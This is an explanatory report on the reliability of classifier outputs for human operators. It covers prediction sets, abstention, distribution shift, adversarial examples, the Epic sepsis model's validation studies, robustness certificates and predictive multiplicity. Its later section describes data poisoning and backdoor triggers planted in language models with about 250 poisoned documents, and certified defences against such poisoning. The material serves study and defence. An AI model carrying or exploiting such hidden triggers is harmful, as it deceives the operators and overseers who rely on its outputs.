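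The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the clinic might have collected. If many clinics each used their own 99 cases, about two-thirds would have true coverage between 87% and 93%. With 1,000 cases, the typical deviation shrinks from about 3 percentage points to 1. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore describes the method as valuable in medicine when the calibration set is large enough, but calls guarantees for a hospital's particular calibration set more relevant in practice.

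The ranking argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases, for instance because the clinic has changed its camera. The sets may then contain the right diagnosis much less than 90% of the time, and nothing on the screen will show this.

### Do prediction sets improve decisions?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Participants named objects photographed from odd angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion expressed in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence, for instance as a politician or a company. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right label about equally often.

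People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed sets of three labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed sets. Conformal sets helped most when the model was confident and the set contained one label instead of three.

The comparison with the model alone is less favourable.

| Task | Model alone | Average size of conformal set | Were people with conformal sets more accurate than the model? |
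|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | Yes |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | No |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | No |

Even people without help beat the model at recognising objects. In the emotion task, the sets contained the right label about 92% of the time, yet participants would have been more accurate if they had always picked the model's top label. When a set had several labels, the screen did not show which one the model ranked highest. The trial shows that conformal sets are better than fixed sets or no help, but it did not compare them with showing the top label and its score.

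On objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people shown conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help. The screen may have contributed to this by presenting the average guarantee as if it held for each case, for example as a 92% probability that the answer was on the list.

Cresswell and colleagues chose tasks that need no special knowledge, so their results may not carry over to experts, who are better placed to choose between plausible labels. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer patient whose prediction set contained two different results for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs, along with "indeterminate", which would suggest another laboratory test before treatment. Across four tasks, the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the top label was wrong. This figure does not measure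 how many errors doctors corrected, and a set that listed every label would reach 100% without being useful.

### Choosing within a set

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set does not show how likely each member is, so operators have to devise their own way of choosing among them. At the skin clinic, a patient with scores of 0.60 for melanoma, 0.20 for a mole and 0.19 for an age spot would get the same set as the patient in the table, whose score for melanoma was 0.31.

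The set can also leave out a diagnosis that should determine the decision. Suppose the scores are calibrated and missing a melanoma is nineteen times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then warranted when the chance of melanoma is above 5%. The patient with a 10% chance should have one, but that patient's set contains only "harmless mole". The clinic chose its 90% target without considering how harmful each error is, so a doctor who assumes the set lists every diagnosis worth worrying about will miss such cases.

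Prediction sets suit a doctor who prepares for the worst diagnosis on the list. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that these sets are the best form of information for someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, but they point out that many decisions call for a different attitude to risk. If the sets were large, a doctor who ordered a biopsy whenever melanoma appeared in one would order many unnecessary biopsies.

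Prediction sets can still remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis they would have missed, and the sets' average coverage does not depend on calibrated scores. Showing a calibrated score beside each label would keep the shortlist and also rank the labels. A shortlist is of little use when there are only two possible labels, because a set containing both means only that the classifier is uncertain.

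### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, which means giving no label and passing the case to a person. The usual rule is to abstain when the top score is below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces errors among the cases the classifier answers, but leaves more for the operator. Suppose a classifier with two labels handles 1,000 cases:

| Classifier answers when its top score is at least | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases passed on |
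|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 85 | 10.6% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 500 |

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such results with an ideal classifier that makes the same errors but gives them all the lowest scores. Here the ideal classifier could answer 835 cases without a mistake. Real classifiers fall short partly because some cases are ambiguous and partly because their scores put cases in the wrong order. Temperature scaling and similar corrections do little to fix the order, since they largely preserve it. Combining several different models can help because it changes the order.

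A low error rate among answered cases does not mean the person and the classifier together make fewer errors. With a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier would have made 80 errors on the 200 cases it passes on, so the operator must get more than 60% of those cases right to improve on it. This may be difficult because cases that are hard for classifiers are often hard for people. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, unaided people were less accurate on cases where the model produced larger sets.

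When a classifier abstains and passes a case to an operator, its reason for abstaining can affect how likely the case is to be positive. Suppose 1% of patients in a screening programme have a disease, and a calibrated classifier abstains when its score is between 0.4 and 0.6. About half of the patients it passes on will have the disease, so a doctor who assumes the usual 1% risk will greatly underestimate theirs. But if the classifier abstains because a scan looks unlike its training data, the disease may be no more common than usual among the patients it passes on. The system should therefore report why it abstained and what share of past cases passed on for that reason were positive.

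Withholding advice on some cases may also affect how people use it on others. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) found that showing AI advice later and only selectively could reduce overreliance when people compared faces, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

### Accuracy on similar cases

Operators can also learn how often the classifier has been right on cases like the current one. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that describing how an AI behaved on particular groups of cases raised people's overall accuracy in some tasks but not in one that used satellite images. Some of the gain came from people relying more on the AI for cases that no description covered.

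*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the approach for doctors. It uses a study of 272 people first reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The participants were American adults recruited online, not doctors. They judged from census details whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, and learned the right answer each time. A classifier that was right on 80% of the cases helped four of the five groups.

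| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Label only | 79.0% |
| Label, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Label and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Label, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers grouped similar people by training a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict which cases the classifier would get wrong. Each final branch formed a group, and participants saw how often the classifier had been right in that group.

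Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them more likely to accept its label but did not significantly improve their decisions. Telling them its accuracy on similar cases did improve their decisions, as Gurney and colleagues emphasise, but the ordinary confidence score improved them at least as much. The study therefore supports giving operators information that varies from case to case, but it does not show that accuracy on similar cases is better than a confidence score.

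The original results do not support another of Gurney and colleagues' claims, that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original researchers had picked the classifier's eight errors so that four came with a suitably low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. People who saw the similar-case figure had about 45% lower odds of accepting the four errors with low figures than people who saw only the label, but almost twice the odds of accepting the four with high figures. The confidence score had the same two effects, and the differences between the two displays were not statistically significant.

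Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the AI better. Gurney and colleagues infer from this that people learn when to trust a system through exposure to it. They may be right, but the experiment did not test this, because every group had the same number of cases and the same feedback.

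## How outputs change when the input changes

Calibrated scores, prediction sets and records of accuracy on similar cases all depend on cases that someone has already checked. The operator's next case may differ from those because of noise, which is ordinary variation such as a blurred scan or a missing blood test. It may differ because of a distribution shift, a lasting difference between current cases and those the developers used to train or calibrate the classifier, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or winter changes the landscape. Or it may be an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err.

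Noise in the input moves scores up and down, but it changes the label mainly in cases near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, a vehicle may score 0.51 in one video frame and 0.49 in the next, which changes its label. The scores are still right on average if the cases used for calibration were just as noisy. Missing values can mislead more, because software often fills the gap with a typical value. A patient whose one abnormal test result has not arrived then gets the same score as a patient whose result was normal.

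A shift can push many cases in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. After a change of scanner, a classifier may keep giving scores of 0.9 when only 70% of those labels are right, and operators can't detect this from any single case. In an adversarial example, an attacker has chosen the change for its effect on the classifier, and an attacker who can push the score past the cut-off can often push it much further. A high score therefore doesn't protect against any of these problems, because the software computes it from the changed input.

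### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the classifier labels the image "tank". A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88.

Suppose every pixel changes by 0.04, about 10 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. If the changes are random, most cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. But if every pixel with a positive weight gets darker and every pixel with a negative weight gets lighter, each change lowers the total by 0.0004, and together they lower it by 4, to −2. The score for "tank" then falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

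A higher score gives little extra protection against such changes. Changes of just over 5 steps per pixel are enough to reverse the label on an image scored 0.88, and about 12 steps are enough for one scored 0.99. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this mechanism and noted that it gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, a change a quarter as large per pixel would have the same effect.

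Deep networks are more complicated than the simple model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from ordinary images to their adversarial versions and found that it crossed many regions in which the network follows different linear formulas. The simple model shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are so sensitive. In that model, deliberate changes moved the total a hundred times as far as random noise did, so a test with random noise is a poor guide to the effect of deliberate changes.

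### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model to predict it. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements much as the simple image classifier does. It gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

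In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays. Readers can work out the table of results from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Many of the correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

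Researchers usually measure a model's discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The two figures measure different things, so the new hospital may not account for all of the difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention.

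In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system, the model's performance depended heavily on timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole stay, 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicions. If so, a doctor who took a high score as independent confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

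Epic objected that the researchers in the 2021 study had used a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A low threshold would not explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The lack of tuning is a stronger objection. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which is better evidence that a change of patients matters. Across published tests, the model's average AUC was 0.65, according to TechTarget's account of a review by researchers at Northwell Health.

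### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each health system adjust the model with data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. For comparison, they set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

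| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score (0 to 100) | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered a relevant test or antibiotics. But the same score means very different things at different sites. Michigan's own threshold already misses 40% of cases, and a nurse who moved there from Emory and still waited for a score of 37 would miss more.

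The study also shows that a missing value can make scores unreliable. Without a blood count, scores in the first hour vary so much that Epic recommends discarding them. At the four sites, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour with no blood count available, so those patients had no usable score before they became ill. Wong and colleagues left these patients out. When they are included, the model caught less than 60% of all sepsis cases.

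In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They first judged each stay by its highest score, using only the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were right. They then checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight. On this measure the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were right, with 24 false alarms for every true one. The second measure is closer to what staff experience, because they must respond to an alert without knowing how the stay will end.

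Hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff, but note that it cannot make alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

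Models do not always perform so much worse at a new hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in the emergency departments of another health system and found an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 over 205,005 visits. The setting may have helped, since Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before admission. Results from elsewhere, good or bad, cannot replace a test on local patients.

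### Calibration after a shift

A shift in the inputs can worsen a classifier's calibration without changing its discrimination. Suppose a new camera adds 1 to every total that a two-class classifier converts to a probability. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but a score of 0.5 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.92. An operator whose threshold for acting is 90% would start acting on cases with an 80% chance of being positive.

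In an early benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened when the inputs shifted, even where accuracy partly held up, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Much of the later work used artificially blurred or distorted copies of standard photographs, which are a poor substitute for real shifts. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that training methods based on heavy artificial distortion did well on such copies but poorly on real changes of setting.

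Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) and tested them on eight tasks with realistic shifts in the input, including new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples and photographs from new places. Models that started from a large pretrained network were much better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch. Averaging several models also helped, especially after recalibrating each one. Methods designed for shift were not reliably better than simpler ones.

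For single models, the most effective step was to add photographs of surface textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, at about a tenth of its size. Temperature scaling on this mixture improved calibration under shift, even for medical images. This is probably because no label is right for a texture, so the correction lowers every confidence score. It also explains why calibration often got worse on cases like the original ones. If a model has been calibrated for a shift, its operator may therefore see scores that are too low when the inputs haven't shifted.

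Recalibrating on cases from the new setting is the more direct remedy. The National Academies say that uncertainty estimates need calibrating to conditions after deployment, and that a self-driving car can do this continuously because it learns within seconds where other vehicles actually went. A hospital may wait days or weeks for a confirmed diagnosis, and its classifier's scores are least trustworthy during that wait. If only the share of positives has changed, the correction to the odds described in the first section is enough. It is not enough if the positives themselves look different, as can happen with a new scanner.

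### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a detector that warns when a case looks unlike the training data. One common kind warns when the classifier is uncertain. Another warns when the case's features, the internal measurements the network computes to reach its label, are far from those of the training cases.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both kinds of method measure something other than unfamiliarity. The first kind would flag the hazy but familiar vehicle discussed earlier, and would miss the unfamiliar bridge layer if the classifier gave it a confident score. The second kind can miss the bridge layer too. Separating tanks from trucks doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes a bridge layer from a tank, so the bridge layer's features may look normal.

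Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data, training on examples of unfamiliar inputs and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove the underlying problem. Models that learn what whole images look like, instead of how to tell classes apart, also have limitations. A warning is still a good reason to look at a case more closely, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the case is familiar. An organisation can learn more about gradual shifts by comparing this month's inputs and confirmed outcomes with last year's, because a change too small to notice in one case may be obvious across a thousand.

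### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that one output would stay the same under any change up to a stated size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for almost any classifier. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The strength of the noise is σ (sigma), its standard deviation. If the most common label has a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up has p_B, no change smaller than

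R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified distance, or radius, is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the winning label's share cannot fall quickly. In the worst case, a change of 0.4 would reduce it from 90% to 68%, and a change of 0.64 would reduce it to 50%, where the label could flip. In practice the software estimates the shares cautiously from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability. The 90% is a share of noisy copies, not the chance that the label is right.

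To measure the distance, the software squares the change in each brightness value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A distance of 0.64 allows a change of 163 steps (out of 255) in a single value, or 16 steps in each of a hundred values. If every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes equally, it allows less than half a step in each of the 150,528 values. Brightening the whole image by one step gives a distance of about 1.5, well outside the guarantee. The label would very probably stay the same, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

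Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certificates can create a false sense of security. A certificate does not show that the label is right, since a classifier that gave every input the same label could certify all of them. It also does not rule out tampering, since an adversarial example can have a certificate too. Standard certificates do not cover changes such as rotating the image. But if an operator knows enough about the attacker's limits to have good reason to think that any tampering was smaller than the certified distance, the certificate establishes that the untouched input would have received the same label.

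### What a certificate costs

Noise strong enough to give a useful guarantee also hides detail that the classifier needs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the noise with a network whose outputs cannot change faster than its input, so the gap between the outputs gives the certified distance directly. The method needs only one run and its guarantee is certain, but it also reduces accuracy, as results on ImageNet photographs show.

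| Source | Certified distance | Right on unaltered images | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57% | 41% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 41% | 22% |

The ordinary ConvNeXt network discussed earlier was right on 86% of such photographs. The networks differ in other ways, so the certificate doesn't account for the whole gap, but an organisation that adopts a certified network should expect more errors on unaltered images.

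Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 runs of the model per image to reach 56% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.14. Their alternative needs only 51 runs, but it certifies 56% of images where full smoothing certifies 70%, and its guarantee holds only on average. In their main test, the alternative could approve up to 5% of inputs after an alteration had changed their label. An attacker who can choose which case to submit might concentrate on those inputs.

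### When to expect an adversary

The National Academies consider guarantees against small image changes useful where there are malicious threats, but say that shifts such as a change in the weather matter more in most applications. Such shifts often cannot be described as a set of simple changes to an image, so the guarantees do not cover them.

Adversaries are a realistic concern where someone gains from a wrong label and controls part of the input, as with fraudsters, network intruders and enemy forces. Some may also be able to tamper with the training data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to an intrusion-detection language model. The model resisted simulated attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers designed the attacks against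 a different model and calculated the two percentages on different sets of cases.

Real adversaries can also make large changes. An attacker needs to be subtle when a person will look at the input and might notice something odd. If only software checks a card payment, a fraudster can freely vary the amount, the time and the shop. An army can hide a vehicle under netting that any analyst can see, and the netting changes the image far more than a certificate covers. The best protection in these cases is information the opponent does not control, such as a phone call to the cardholder or a radar image of the vehicle.

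Few patients have a reason to hide sepsis from a model, so a hospital with a limited budget would do better to check the model's predictions against a few hundred local outcomes before switching it on than to pay for robustness certificates. The check is worth repeating whenever the hospital's equipment or patients change.

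## How outputs change when the training data changes

A classifier's output depends on its training cases as well as on the case it is classifying. If a hospital had collected its training records a month later, the resulting classifier would have been slightly different. It would probably have been just as accurate overall, but it might have given some patients the opposite label.

### Equally good models that disagree

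In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate classifiers disagree about particular predictions. In their simplest example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and each of four classifiers mislabels a different group and labels the other three correctly. All four classifiers are 75% accurate, yet every person's label depends on which one the developer picks.

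Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose label would change under at least one competing model, and discrepancy is the largest share that would change if the developer switched to any one of them. In the example, these are 100% and 50%. On records of American defendants collected to study COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, models within 1% of the best accuracy had an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of over 17%. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the models that disagreed most.

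Self-consistency describes what ordinary retraining would do to one case. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the chance that two retrained models give the case the same label. To estimate it, they draw a new training set at random from the original one, so that some cases appear more than once and others drop out, and train a model on it. They do this 101 times. If B₁ of the B models say yes and B₀ say no,

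self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1)).

Suppose 60 of 101 retrained models predict yes for a case and 41 predict no. Self-consistency is then 1 − (2 × 60 × 41)/(101 × 100), or 0.51, which means that two retrained models give the same output for this case 51% of the time. Two coin tosses would match 50% of the time. The operator sees the output of only one model, which may be highly accurate overall, and nothing on the screen distinguishes this case from one where all 101 models give the same output.

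Cooper and colleagues found that about half the cases in the COMPAS records had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. A self-consistency of 0.7 corresponds to a split of roughly 83 to 18.

Models can also predict the same labels but give different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. A doctor who treats patients with a risk above 10% would treat this person if using the second model but not the first.

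### What retraining does to real cases

The amount of disagreement varies widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, their main experiments used 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The 50 networks disagreed on 1.2% of blood-cell images with one design and on 50% of breast ultrasound images with another.

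The second figure counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 networks differed from the rest, and it comes from only 546 ultrasound images for training and 156 for testing. With so few test images, the main statistical test could not distinguish networks whose accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points. A more sensitive test in the same paper did distinguish many of them from the best network, so some of these "equally valid" models were probably worse.

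In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They retrained each model 100 times, either on new samples of patients or on the same sample with a new random start. For large neural networks, the random start alone could change a patient's estimated risk about as much as a new sample did. Logistic regression often performed as well overall, and its estimates were much more stable.

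More data reduces only some of the disagreement between models. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025), 59,400 models estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for the same 100 patients, with surgery recommended at a risk of 10% or more. The table shows the average share of models whose recommendation for a patient differed from the majority's.

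| What differed between the models | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of patients | 6% | 1% |
| Sample, modelling method, definition of measurements and hospital | 12% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients and all these differences included, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average. Some of this spread comes from distribution shift, since the test patients all came from Leuven and some models were trained on data from patients in Rome or Malmö. But a hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere faces the same kind of shift.

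*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement among 78 simple scoring models built to predict whether people released from Catalan prisons would return to prison for a new offence. Two models picked at random agreed about a prisoner 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of prisoners. By the paper's formula, if each of the 78 models were wrong about 35% of cases, two picked at random could agree as little as 54% of the time. The actual models mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about prisoners whose scores were near the cut-off.

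The 91% may be too optimistic, because all 78 models learned from the same training set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of a single training set on artificial data in which half the cases had a 50/50 chance of either outcome. Models trained on one fixed sample largely agreed even about those cases. Retraining 200 models on random resamples of the data gave a much more accurate estimate of the uncertainty.

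### Does the instability reach the decision?

An unstable score can do harm only if it affects the operator's decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores affected admissions decisions at a selective American university. One model was trained on one year of applications and another on two. The models predicted admission about equally well, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

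Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the margin of error also allows for an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, more than a quarter of the lower rate. The result is partly due to the setting. In nearly half the disagreements, the scores differed by a single point, and officers also had essays and recommendation letters, which were far more informative than the score. The experiment cannot show whether officers weighed the score sensibly or ignored it. An analyst with 72 seconds and little other information might rely on it much more.

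### Wrong labels and biased labels

Comparing retrained models reveals errors only where the models disagree. If the training labels are consistently wrong, every retrained model will learn the same mistake.

Systematic labelling errors are more dangerous than random ones. If labellers mark 5% of images wrongly at random, a perfect classifier will appear to be 95% accurate, but with enough examples the errors tend to cancel out in training. If radiologists regularly miss tumours behind the heart and label those X-rays "healthy", the classifier learns to label such images healthy too. These outputs then count as correct in testing, because the same radiologists labelled the test set. Accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score all compare outputs with the recorded labels, so none of them can reveal an error in the labels.

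A label can also accurately record something other than the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. Singh and Castillo note that some tools for predicting reoffending, including COMPAS, learn from records of new arrests. An arrest is not a conviction, and arrest rates often differ between groups. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% of those in group B. The records will show rates of 24% and 15%. A classifier that gives these scores is perfectly calibrated to the arrest records within each group, and would even pass a test of multicalibration, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

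The only way to find such errors is to compare the labels in a random sample of cases with better evidence, such as biopsy results or a second panel of experts. Singh and Castillo used a similar check when they wrote software to label prison records. Sentencing specialists reviewed random samples and explained each error, and the researchers revised the software's rules until its labels matched the specialists' judgments. Operators should ask who or what decided the labels. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, learned from billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for.

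### Which training cases moved this output?

An influence estimate measures how much one training case raised or lowered a particular score. The direct method is to remove the case, retrain and compare the scores, but doing this for each of 10,000 training cases means 10,000 retrainings. Faster methods estimate how removing the case would have shifted the model's weights and how that shift would have changed the score.

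Reliable estimates would be useful to operators. An image analyst who doubts a "tank" label could look at the training images that most influenced it. If several showed bridge-laying vehicles mislabelled as tanks, the analyst would have a reason to reject the label and an error to report to the developers.

The usual shortcut assumes that training leads to one best set of weights, which shifts slightly when a case is removed. That is reasonable for logistic regression, but deep networks have many equally good solutions, and chance helps determine which one training reaches. Suppose the shortcut estimates that removing one image would lower a score from 0.62 to 0.60. If a new random start could move the same score anywhere between 0.50 and 0.70, the estimate describes one training run and is a poor guide to the evidence for the label. Miller and Blume's results suggest that this concern is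 realistic, since the random start could matter as much as replacing the whole training sample, let alone one case. Averaging the estimates over many retrained networks would help, but it would give up much of the saving in computation. Operators should therefore treat a list of "most influential" cases from a single deep network as a set of leads to check.

### Tampering with the training data

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained classifier does. The attacker may want to make it less accurate in general or to change its output for particular cases. In a backdoor attack, the tampering trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger, a feature that the attacker can later add to an input. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests will miss the problem unless a test case happens to contain the trigger.

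A few bad examples can affect a model even when the training collection is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant a trigger, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

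The trigger in these experiments made the model produce gibberish, which any operator would notice. A wrong label on a security alert would be much harder to spot. The experiments do not show how many documents a subtler attack would need, or whether the number stays constant in much larger models. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a different trigger that the researchers tested. Still, the size of a training collection is no evidence that it is safe, so an organisation that uses a language model to sort alerts or documents has reason to ask where the training data came from.

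### A certificate for the training data

Retraining on random resamples of the same training data offers little protection against poisoning, because a poisoned example may appear in many of the resamples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead splits the training data into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and outputs the label with the most votes. Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

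Suppose 70 of 100 sub-models vote "tank", 20 vote "truck" and 10 vote for other labels. Each vote that moves from "tank" to "truck" narrows the lead by two, so after 25 changes the count is 45 to 45. A fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in the system's list. The "tank" label is therefore certain to survive any 25 additions or removals if "tank" comes before "truck" in the list, but only 24 if it comes after.

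An altered example counts as two changes, because altering it is equivalent to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part. The certificate covers only 12 altered examples in either case. A second version of the method assumes that an attacker can change labels but not images. It keeps each image in the same part whatever its label, so a changed label counts as one change and the certificate again covers 25 (or 24) changed labels.

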